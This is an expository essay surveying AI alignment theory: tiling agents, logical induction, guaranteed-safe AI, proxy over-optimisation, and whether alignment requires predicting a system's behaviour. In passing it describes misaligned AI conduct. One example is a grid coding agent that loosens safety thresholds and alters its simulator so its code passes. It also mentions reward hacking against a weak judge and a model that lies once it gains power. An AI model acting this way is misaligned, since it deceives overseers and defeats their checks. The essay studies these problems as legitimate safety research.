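In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) looked for agents that would approve successors very similar to themselves, with similar goals, so that the design would repeat from one generation to the next like a pattern of tiles. One solution, Marcello's Waterfall, uses an endless sequence of slightly different proof systems, each of which lets the agent trust the next. However, the agent has to change itself at every step.

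Another fault of the waterfall is the procrastination paradox, in which too much self-trust can let an agent put off an important task forever. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) showed this in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes, and may wait if it can prove that the button will get pressed anyway. It knows that tomorrow's agent will follow the same rule, and it trusts that agent's proofs, so it concludes that the button will get pressed and waits. Every later agent reasons in the same way, so the button never gets pressed.

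Another solution, model polymorphism, avoids both the paradox and the Löbian obstacle. It treats the number of levels left as an unknown that falls by one with each generation, and the agent has to show that its plan works whatever that number is. Researchers were still dissatisfied because the agent trusts an exact copy of itself for only some of its goals, according to *Vingean Reflection*, a write-up of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the group behind most of this work. If the agent sees a copy make a difficult decision that it also faces, it can't save time by making the same choice, even though it can prove that the copy takes only safe actions.

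Most of the agents in the write-up can't rely on their own notes. Suppose one of them proves a difficult theorem, runs short of memory, and writes the result in a notebook. A week later, it can infer from the note that it once proved the theorem, but not that the theorem is true. Most agents of this type with a strict safety requirement would also want to destroy themselves, because they can't prove that they will be safe in future.

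It isn't obvious that an agent should trust its copies, though. A commenter on the write-up imagined an agent that knows it takes only safe actions. If someone told it that it was about to take a certain action, it would conclude that the action was safe and take it, whatever it was. The commenter wanted every decision to have been checked by some version of the agent. The write-up's reply was to require that the copy had made its own decision, without imitating anyone.

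These problems all come from formal logic, but modern AI systems don't decide what to do by proving theorems. In MIRI's *New report* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares accept that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but consider proof the best available formal model of abstract reasoning about a successor. Someone at MIRI, answering reviewers for the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote that the systems MIRI had in mind need not resemble theorem-provers any more than people do. That makes the research hard to judge. If a real system would trust its successors from experience and informal argument, as people trust their colleagues, Löb's theorem doesn't prevent that trust, but the system has no proof that the trust is justified.

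Attempts to build such an agent did not get very far in the 2010s. Ramana Kumar, who used a theorem prover in one attempt, told the Future of Life Institute (2019) that his team had built "a lot of the requisite infrastructure" and better understood what a prototype based on model polymorphism would require.

### Trust between agents that maximise expected utility

Löb's theorem applies to proof, and Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that it doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) use this to look for agents that trust themselves without proving theorems. On their definition, an agent trusts its later self if it wouldn't prefer to modify that self when given the chance. The same definition covers people deciding whether to trust an AI system, and an AI system that is content to let people make their own decisions, including decisions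 to modify it.

The agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation. In a standard example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being willing to pay is worth $45 on average, so an agent that would refuse after seeing heads has a reason to rewrite itself to pay. An updateless agent already pays, so it has no such reason to change.

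Demski and colleagues first prove that an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided only its outward behaviour affects its rewards. This result is not much use for Vingean reflection, because the agent has to work out every future action in advance. They then prove a similar result for an agent that chooses one action at a time. This agent doesn't know its later actions, only that each will be the one its decision rule ranks highest.

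The more realistic theorem needs five assumptions. One is that a self-modification can change the agent's response to only one observation. Another is that the agent estimates the value of its future choice to be at least as high as that of the best available option, though it doesn't yet know which option that is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and admit that the assumption is "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle". An agent that overrated its future choices would also meet this assumption, so the theorem doesn't distinguish justified self-trust from overconfidence. They present their results as mathematical sketches.

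A perfect tiling theorem would remove the need to know what later versions will do. Somebody else would still have to check whether the first agent's goals are good, because an agent with a harmful goal would also approve successors that share it.

Developers can also skip the proofs and test each successor. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a real program, named after Schmidhuber's, that modifies its own code, scores the resulting agents on tasks, and keeps a growing archive of them. No Löbian obstacle arises, because nobody proves anything about the successors. But the scores cover only the tasks in the test, so this method has the usual limits of testing in every generation.

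### Probabilities for computations nobody has run

An overseer may have to decide whether to approve a system before anyone has proved it safe or unsafe. If she has the code but can't run it, she needs a sensible probability for what it will do, even though the answer is already fixed. A theory of logical uncertainty should explain what makes such a probability sensible.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes these probabilities as prices in a market. Every mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner's probability for a sentence φ on day *n*, written $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi)$, is the price at which it will buy or sell that sentence's share, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%.

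The market's prices change as the reasoner has more time to think. The market is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trader who can risk only a limited amount can make unlimited profits from it. The traders are programs that must choose their trades in polynomial time, so the work they do on day *n* can't grow faster than some fixed power of *n*. A standard argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept bets that are certain to lose money. Demski and colleagues explain that logical induction weakens this test to require only that the reasoner not be easy to exploit, because a reasoner with limited time can't avoid losing to a bookmaker who knows all of mathematics.

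The cellular automaton Rule 30 is a small example. Suppose that on day *n* the market prices the sentence "cell number 2ⁿ in the centre column is black". By day 40, that cell is more than a trillion rows down, and the obvious way to find its colour takes about 10²⁴ updates. No trader can keep up by running the rule. Suppose also that half of these cells are black but the market keeps charging 20 cents. A trader could buy a share, wait for a proof of the cell's colour, and then buy another. It would make 30 cents a share on average, with no limit to its total profit, so a logical inductor can't keep charging 20 cents forever.

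The price has to approach 50 cents if no fast program can predict these cells better than a coin toss. If a fast program can find a pattern in them, the prices must eventually reflect it, because otherwise the program could profit by trading on the pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor can learn in this way to give good probabilities to many sentences long before anyone proves or refutes them. An overseer could in principle ask for the price of "this program deletes the records when given this input" without running the program.

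However, she doesn't know when the price will become accurate. The criterion forbids only unlimited profits, so a trader could make a billion dollars from bad prices before they improved. *Logical Induction* includes a lemma showing that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days, so the prices for the first million days could be nonsense. An overseer would want a guarantee such as "by day 1,000, the price is within five cents of the best estimate anyone could make in the time", but the criterion implies no such guarantee. The known algorithm for finding the prices is also far too slow to use.

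Logical induction shows how someone can have reasonable beliefs about a computation without running it. It treats those beliefs as market prices, which are guaranteed to be reliable only in the long run. A few bad prices might not matter to a trader over that time, but one of them could concern the decision that causes a catastrophe. Logical induction also doesn't account for deadlines, and meeting one is usually the hard part for an overseer.

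Logical inductors also come to trust their own reasoning, and Kumar suggested that they might solve the problem of self-reference. Demski and colleagues report that an attempt to combine them with updateless decision theory did not lead to a tiling theorem. One reason is that an updateless agent relies on its earliest beliefs, which can be almost anything in a logical inductor.

### Guarantees that depend on a model of the world

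Whether an action hurts anyone depends on the world as well as on logic. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, therefore proposes that an AI system should come with a quantitative guarantee based on three things:

- A world model describes how the system's environment behaves, including every possible effect of the system that matters for safety.
- A safety specification is a precise statement of the property the system must have.
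- A verifier establishes that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The guarantee can be a proof that failure is impossible in the model, or a limit on its probability, such as

$$P_M(\text{the system violates } S) \le \varepsilon,$$

where *M* is the world model and *S* the specification. The model doesn't have to be complete. Where possible, it should err on the side of caution by allowing for more than can really happen.

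A hypothetical warehouse robot travels at up to 1 metre per second and needs half a second to notice a person and stop. The specification is that it must never hit anyone while moving. The world model assumes that people can walk in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. In half a second, the robot covers at most half a metre and a person at most one and a half, so a brake that comes on whenever anyone is within 2 metres is enough. This short proof covers every route the robot might take. An enormous neural network could therefore choose the routes without anyone having to understand or predict it, provided it can't interfere with the brake.

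Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this kind of verification, because the verifier is allowed to reject systems that are in fact safe. But that caution can make a system much less useful, and in a crowded warehouse the robot might hardly move.

A more serious criticism is that the proof is only as good as the world model. Someone who sprints at 6 metres per second can cover 3 metres before the robot stops. If δ is the probability that the real world behaves in some relevant way that the model doesn't allow for, the most the overseer can conclude is that

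$$P(\text{the system violates } S) \le \varepsilon + \delta.$$

If the verifier proves that ε is one in a million, but she thinks there is a 1% chance that the model has left out something important, her upper bound on the real risk is just over 1%. Reducing ε to one in a billion would barely change that bound.

A system may use a feature of its environment that its designers left out of their model. Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment by Bird and Layzell in which an evolutionary algorithm had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The algorithm would not have found this solution on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant, and even a correct proof about that simulated board would not have covered the radio. The more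 widely a system searches for solutions, the more likely it is to find ones like this.

Specifications can also be hard to write. "No moving robot hits a person" is easy to define, but nobody has a formal definition of harm that covers fraud, manipulation and the slow loss of someone's livelihood. A system that gives advice affects the world through the people who follow it, so its world model would have to include human psychology. Where people can't write the specification, they may have to judge individual plans instead, perhaps with the help of debate.

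By 2026 researchers had some of the components for simple environments. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (February 2026) cites agents that learn world models with measurable error, and algorithms that improve an agent's policy with a guarantee that the change is safe. In other work, researchers turned what a network had learned into symbols and used them to assemble larger controllers. The paper presents the combination of these methods as a vision for the next generation of agents, which would keep refining their world models as they act, check their plans against those models, and detect when their behaviour departs from the specification.

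If the agent learns its model, people have less of it to write by hand, but the overseer has to trust that the measured error will stay small in places the agent has not yet been. An agent that updates its model after a surprise can predict better next time, as long as the surprise did no irreversible damage.

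## Whether alignment requires prediction, and whether the difficulties are the same

An overseer who approves a system without knowing its actions still relies on a belief about where those actions will lead. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that this makes the prediction problem more fundamental than alignment. They say that to know a system shares our values, we have to know what kinds of states it will work towards. If nobody can predict that, nobody can solve the alignment problem, however well people choose the values they want the system to have.

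*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* calls the connection between alignment and prediction a conceptual truth. Under its definition, a system that merely happened to share our values wouldn't count as a solution, because a solution requires good reason to expect that the system shares them. The paper's thesis is therefore about establishing that a system is aligned. A system can be aligned without anyone knowing it, but that doesn't help an overseer decide whether to switch it on.

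### Three views of a utility function

The obvious reply is that we only need to know what a system is trying to do. We don't have to predict the next move of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, because we know the move will bring it closer to winning. Similarly, if a system's utility function matches our own, we can let it choose its own actions. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this argument "intriguing but fallacious" because they think it assumes knowledge we don't have, and they defend this objection on three views of what a utility function is.

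On the first view, a utility function is a summary of behaviour. Saying that rabbits want carrots means that they tend to eat them. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that we can't use such a summary to avoid predicting behaviour, since we would need to know the behaviour before we could write the summary. But we can write the summary from past behaviour and use it to predict future behaviour. Someone who has seen a rabbit choose carrots over parsnips on ten evenings can make a good guess about the eleventh. The problem is that the summary helps much less in a new kind of situation, which is where an overseer most needs it.

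On the second view, a system learns its utility function in training. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a robot that has learned to find a red square in a labyrinth. Its designers think it has learned to solve labyrinths, but it may have learned to value red, and may cover the floor with red paint if it gets some. *Taming the Fire of Intelligence* points out that developers can find out what a chess program has learned by running it, but can't safely do this with a system that might be dangerous.

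The essay applies the same reasoning to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. Kuhn thinks this makes systems no more predictable, since nobody can know in advance whether what a model learns will carry over to new contexts. That claim is too strong for everyday use of a model. Ordinary GPT-4o almost never gave the malicious answers that Betley's team later produced by fine-tuning it, and a forecaster could have relied on that. But the same example supports Kuhn's worry about new contexts, because a small amount of further training changed the model's behaviour.

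Developers can also look for a learned objective without predicting what the system will do. *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment* lists three approaches: training systems in a way that makes the resulting goal predictable, examining their internal workings, and testing them in a secure environment. None of these is reliable yet, which is a serious practical problem but doesn't make the reply about AlphaGo fallacious.

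On the third view, engineers build the utility function into the system. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that knowing this function would solve the prediction problem, but they regard such systems as "a technological fantasy". Developers train current models to minimise an error function, and we can infer little from that function about what the finished model will pursue.

They concede too much here. An overseer can know exactly what a system is trying to achieve without knowing whether the result will be in her target set. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) recalls King Midas, who wished clearly that everything he touched would turn to gold, and starved when the wish was granted.

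The overseer may also lack facts about the world. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes an AI system that helps a drug company improve a protein interaction. This may be harmless as far as anyone knows at the time. If a new pathogen later appears that depends on a closely related interaction, the same knowledge could help someone make it more dangerous. Even complete information about the system's aims would not have revealed this risk.

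### What an overseer has to know

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show that an overseer must know something about a system's aims or the outcomes it tends to produce, but not that she must predict its actions. *Taming the Fire of Intelligence* calls for predicting only "some aspects" of a system's behaviour, although Kuhn writes in the discussion below it that alignment requires predicting an AI's actions.

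The difference matters because the arguments that prediction is impossible mostly concern the more demanding kind of prediction. The argument from world models is about predicting a system's actions, and the self-prediction argument is about certainty. Neither shows that people can't know, with reasonable confidence, that a system is trying to keep its operators informed. So even if both arguments succeeded, it wouldn't follow that alignment is impossible.

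One commenter objected that "inherently unpredictable" doesn't mean "inherently unsafe" unless safe systems are a vanishingly small share of all possible systems, which nobody has proved. Kuhn replied that he needs only the weaker claim that it is reasonable to treat an advanced system as dangerous if we don't know its utility function. This is a sensible rule for deciding whether to run a system, but it is a rule for when we don't know the system's aims, and better evidence about them would change the decision.

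They also worry that any predictor good enough for the job might itself need predicting. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a way to stop this regress. It distinguishes between honestly predicting what agents will do and being an agent that makes predictions to influence what happens. The proposed system, Scientist AI, would only make honest predictions, and could serve as a guardrail inside other systems. An overseer would still need good evidence that training hadn't given the predictor preferences of its own, but wouldn't need to know its predictions in advance.

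### Why alignment might get harder

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's second argument is that alignment gets harder as systems become more intelligent. A system usually pursues a proxy, an objective that differs somewhat from what people want, either because the designers left something out or because training distorted it. A more capable system will pursue the proxy further, so Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that overseers need to know a system's goal more accurately as it becomes more capable. Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, also expects more capable systems to be harder to align.

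They base this on a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. In its model, people care about several features of the world, but the agent's objective mentions only some of them. Because resources are limited, improving one feature eventually makes another worse.

Suppose an agent divides 10 units of a resource between two uses, giving *a* units to one and *b* to the other. The true value of a division is √*a* + √*b*, but the agent's objective is only √*a*.

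| *a* | *b* | Proxy, √*a* | True value, √*a* + √*b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.45 | 4.45 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

If the agent starts with *a* = 1, pursuing the proxy raises the true value until the two uses get equal shares. But as *a* goes from 6 to 10, the proxy rises from 2.45 to 3.16 while the true value falls from 4.45 to 3.16. A weak agent that can't get past 6 therefore serves people better than a strong one that reaches 10. Because returns diminish, each extra unit of *a* adds less than the one before, and each unit taken from *b* subtracts more.

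Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community, but the system's objective includes only two of these. Whichever two they choose, the true value to the designers rises at first and eventually falls below where it started.

The theorem has two conditions. If both hold, pursuing any fixed, incomplete objective will eventually push the true value below any given level. First, moving far enough from the present state in any direction must lead to something impossible or undesirable. Formally, for any given value, the set of feasible states with at least that value must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Second, at least one feature that the objective leaves out must be able to fall low enough. The small example doesn't meet the second condition,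 because *b* can't go below zero and the true value never drops below 3.16. If the true value were ln *a* + ln *b* instead, it would fall without limit as *b* approached zero.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, estimate how much information designers would have to supply to make an objective safe. They consider fixed objectives that score only outcomes. If *r*\* is what the designers really want and *r̂* is the objective the agent gets, their bound has the form

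$$I(r^*; \hat{r}) \ge \frac{1}{p} \times D$$

where *I* is the number of bits that *r̂* contains about *r*\*. *D* grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one acceptable outcome. The probability *p* is the best chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome. If *p* is tiny, most acceptable outcomes will turn out to be unattainable, so the objective has to identify a great many alternatives. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that one outcome might take terabytes to describe and that the designers might need millions or billions of them.

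This result depends heavily on the assumption that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. People's values don't fit this assumption, since someone who knows that a blackout would be terrible in one town doesn't need to be told separately about the next. Marklund and colleagues extend their theorem to groups of similar outcomes, but they still assume that the groups are independent of one another, and they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work. The theorem also doesn't cover objectives that score actions directly, such as imitating what a person would do.

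### Errors, omissions and corrections

Even perfect pursuit of a slightly wrong objective doesn't always do much harm. Suppose the agent in the small example gives *b* half the weight it should, so that it maximises √*a* + ½√*b*. Its best choice is then *a* = 8 and *b* = 2. The true value is 4.24, only about 5% below the maximum of 4.47, and greater ability won't lower it further. So a more capable system doesn't always need a more accurate objective. In this example, leaving *b* out is much more dangerous than giving it the wrong weight.

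A small error can still be disastrous if it rewards the agent for something that should only be a means to an end. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can reach a goal worth *M*, but must then spend a long time in an ordinary state. The proxy also gives a reward of *M*/20 for each step the agent spends at a stepping stone on the way. If the agent can reach the goal only once every 100 steps, pursuing it earns an average of *M*/100 per step, so the agent stays at the stepping stone and never reaches the goal.

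*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment* gives another reason to expect the difficulty to grow. An agent's estimates of value depend on its model of the world, and a better model is harder to predict. But an agent's estimates of value are different from its goal. It may be hard to anticipate how AlphaGo will rate its chances in some position, but its goal is to win, and a stronger Go program with better estimates has the same goal.

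More capable systems should be better at working out what people mean. A system that understood people well would know that Midas didn't want his food to turn to gold. This understanding helps only if the system's objective is to do what people mean. A system with another objective could use the same understanding to tell its overseers what they wanted to hear.

People could also change the objective as they go. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's version, a person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and tells the agent to work on whatever would now add the most value. In the small example, she would tell it to increase *a* until *a* reached 5, then to increase *b* if it overshot. This works only if the agent doesn't waste resources, change the world faster than people can react, or interfere with their ability to correct it. If it might destroy large amounts of *b* for a tiny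 gain in *a*, the safest choice is to switch it off immediately and gain nothing.

They also consider an agent that leaves every feature outside its objective unchanged. In the small example, this restriction would stop the agent from doing anything, because it can increase *a* only by reducing *b*. If people also update the objective at each interval, choosing a new pair of features, one that currently matters a lot and one that matters little, the restriction and the updates together lead to the best possible state. But it is hard to make an agent leave unlisted features unchanged.

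Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that none of this avoids prediction. Corrigibility, a system's openness to correction, replaces a single choice of objective with a series of choices, each of which requires a prediction. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent is uncertain about what people want and learns it from them, so its designers have to predict that it will eventually settle on the right objective.

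They are right that the overseer still has to know something, but it may be something much easier to establish. In the small example, she only had to compare *a* with *b* at the current moment, without writing down the full value of every division, and be confident that the agent would respond. That confidence may be hard to justify for a capable system, since changing its objective usually lowers its expected score on the present one. Marklund and colleagues regard it as an open question when continual updating can prevent a catastrophe.

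They also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. Roughly, even an objective that contains very little information can do some good if the designers limit how hard the agent pursues it, just as stopping at 6 was better than going on to 10. But the designers then give up some of what a more capable system could do.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use their argument to question the plan to rely on future AI systems to solve alignment problems just in time. Nobody knows whether the difficulty of alignment will grow faster than the help those systems can provide. This uncertainty remains even if the theorem has less force than they think.

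### Comparing the five sources

The argument from over-optimisation is about a system with a wrong objective, and only some kinds of unpredictability involve one. In the table below, an objective is "right" if the system actually pursues it and it covers everything the overseer cares about. A source of unpredictability "pushes" if it makes outcomes drift in a consistent direction, and "scatters" if it only makes them vary.

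| Source | Would it remain if the objective were right? | Would more computing power remove it? | Does it push or scatter? | Can the outcome be predicted without the actions? | Can the overseer recognise a failure afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater ability | Yes, but it would matter much less | For repeating the actions, yes; for judging them, no | Pushes, towards whatever the objective favours | Yes, if she knows the objective | Usually, unless the system hides it or she can't understand it |
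| Undecidability | Yes, but she would have less need of a universal checker | No | Neither | Yes, for suitable designs | Harm, yes; permanent safety, no |
| No shortcut to the result | Yes | Often, with the inputs and a faster machine | Scatters | Sometimes, in less detail | Usually |
| Intended policy that nobody can compute | Yes | For chess, in principle; for AIXI, no | Mostly scatters | Often | Often not |
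| Training | Erratic errors, yes; wrong aims, no | No, though it allows more tests | Both | Sometimes, from tests that resemble real use | Usually, once it appears |

Some of these entries are open to dispute. Yampolskiy's worry about side effects doesn't change the first entry for greater ability, because an objective that covers everything the overseer cares about also covers side effects. The system may still make mistakes, but greater ability should generally make them rarer. The hard part is checking that the objective is right.

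Undecidability doesn't steer a system's behaviour in any direction or make it more random, because it limits what a checker can establish about all programs and has no effect on what any of them does. The containment proof used a program that harms people if some arbitrary calculation stops. A system with the right objective would have no reason to make a harmful action depend on such a calculation. The theorem would still be true, but the overseer wouldn't need a method that works for every possible program. She could recognise any harm when it happened, but ten years without harm wouldn't prove that a program was permanently safe.

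With enough computing power, an overseer could in principle check what a trained network does in every situation, if its inputs are limited in length. In practice, there are far too many possible messages to check, even short ones. She would also have to judge each answer and reproduce the circumstances in which the system will act. A faster computer would let her run many more tests, but they might not include the situation in which a wrong aim first matters.

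If nobody can compute the intended policy, the system's errors will mostly be scattered, since a planner that miscalculates has no particular reason to err in one direction. But if the system is trained against an imperfect judge, its errors may shift towards ones the judge misses. This happened when Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a Gemini model against a weaker judge without a critic (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026).

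A wrong aim produces consistent errors, or bias, while erratic behaviour produces variance. Marklund and colleagues explain why consistent errors can be much worse. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network will probably fall over, but a superintelligent robot that maximised a random function would reorganise the world into something people might not recognise. In their model, catastrophe results from pursuing the wrong aim competently. But the robot that falls over is harmless because it can't do anything, whereas a capable system that acts well 9,999 times and at random once still has all its abilities when it acts at random.

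The entries about recognising a failure depend on what counts as one. Großmann points out that an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may cause none. He imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, in 2000. If Transformers later caused severe harm, judging the system by the consequences would mean calling it misaligned, although it had done what people wanted at the time. He therefore recommends setting the standard in advance, as courts do when they judge negligence by what a person could have known. An intended policy can't serve as that standard if nobody can compute it.

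### Four ways to run a power grid

Suppose an AI system runs a region's electricity grid, and the overseer wants a reliable supply and no injuries. If the system is very capable and has the right aim, she can't predict which power stations it will start tonight, but she can expect fewer blackouts than before. If a freak storm brings the network down, that isn't evidence that the aim was wrong. Being unable to predict the system's actions does no harm in itself, but a system with nearly the right aim might look the same to her for years.

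A system can be predictable and still be misaligned. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent for a power grid whose objective is to reduce the number of outages and pass simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. A completely predictable version of this agent might raise the threshold by 5% after every shutdown. Its overseer could calculate that the threshold would double after about 15 shutdowns and that there would eventually be a fire. The agent would still be misaligned, but she would know not to switch it on.

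An erratic system with the right aim presents a different problem. If it makes 1,000 decisions a day and gets one in 10,000 badly wrong, it will make a serious error about every ten days. Knowing that its aim is right doesn't prevent these errors, but running two copies and acting only when they agree might. If their errors are independent, both will go wrong together only about once in 100 million decisions, or once in 270 years.

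Finally, suppose the objective is to run the grid as the region's people would want after unlimited reflection on price, reliability and pollution. One winter the system cuts off a factory's power for two days to keep the price of heating down. As with the malaria programme, the overseer may have predicted the decision a week earlier and still be unable to tell whether it was right. A second copy of the system might agree with the first and be wrong for the same reason. She can still check whether the system keeps to firm limits, such as never cutting off a hospital.

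### One difficulty or several

An argument by the philosopher Marcus Arvan could support the view that all these sources share one difficulty. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, a 2025 opinion piece in Scientific American, he argues that safety tests can never show which goal a language model has learned. He compares a model that tells the truth with one that tells the truth until it gains power on some later date and then lies. Before that date, all the evidence fits both. Endless other goals would fit it too, so he concludes that we can discover misalignment only after a model misbehaves.

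This idea extends well beyond training. In every case, the overseer wants to know whether

$$\text{Outcome}(x) \in T \quad \text{for every situation } x,$$

where *T* is the target set, and she can examine only a small number of situations. A stronger player's past moves don't determine the next one. A program that has run for a year may stop tomorrow. Nobody can find the next cell of Rule 30 by looking at the earlier ones, and a person who has reflected for a week may change her mind in the second. On this view, the sources are different ways in which limited evidence fails to settle an unlimited question.

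Some also argue that the difficulties of alignment and prediction have a common cause. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) argues that general intelligence requires open-ended behaviour, autonomy and lifelong learning, and that these inevitably make dangerous behaviour possible. It concludes that perfect alignment is the wrong goal. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly suspect a basic trade-off between intelligence and predictability. People want advanced AI because it can find answers they can't, so it wouldn't be surprising if they couldn't anticipate those answers.

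But limited evidence is a problem for every prediction. All our observations of bridges also fit the theory that steel will lose its strength tomorrow. Engineers dismiss that theory because they know something about steel, and an overseer can sometimes know something about an AI system's design. If a proof covers every situation, as it did for the warehouse robot with an independent brake, she doesn't have to examine them one by one. Arvan himself recommends controlling AI systems as we control people, through policing and social incentives. That advice would be useless if we could learn nothing from past behaviour about how a system would respond to incentives.

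The sources of unpredictability also don't need a common cause, because most of them can occur alone. Rule 30 has no known shortcut for predicting it, although it isn't intelligent. The CoinRun agent ran past the coin although it was much less capable than the people watching it. No computer can follow AIXI's policy, although Hutter defined it without training anything. A grandmaster can surprise an amateur even though the grandmaster has the right aim and both players know exactly what counts as winning.

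Unpredictability can make a system safer when the person trying to predict it is an attacker. *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) considers people who can influence a language model only by putting examples in its prompt. It shows that the number of mistakes the model makes on forbidden requests can be impossible to approximate, even in principle, so an attacker may be unable to predictably break its safeguards. This protection depends on developers keeping secret the safe answers they used for alignment, which makes it harder for the public to have a say in what those answers should be.

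The case for several difficulties is stronger, because the power-grid examples need different remedies. Adding a second copy of the system reduces erratic errors but doesn't correct a wrong aim. Correcting the aim doesn't reveal what people would want after unlimited reflection. Faster computers help with a calculation that has no shortcut, but can't provide a universal checker. The overseer asks the same form of question about each source of unpredictability, but a method that answers it for one source may be useless for another.

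The difficulties can still make one another worse. A wrong aim does much more damage in a capable system than in a weak one, as the example with 10 units showed. And if nobody can compute the intended policy, the overseer may not notice that the aim is wrong even while she watches the system pursue it.
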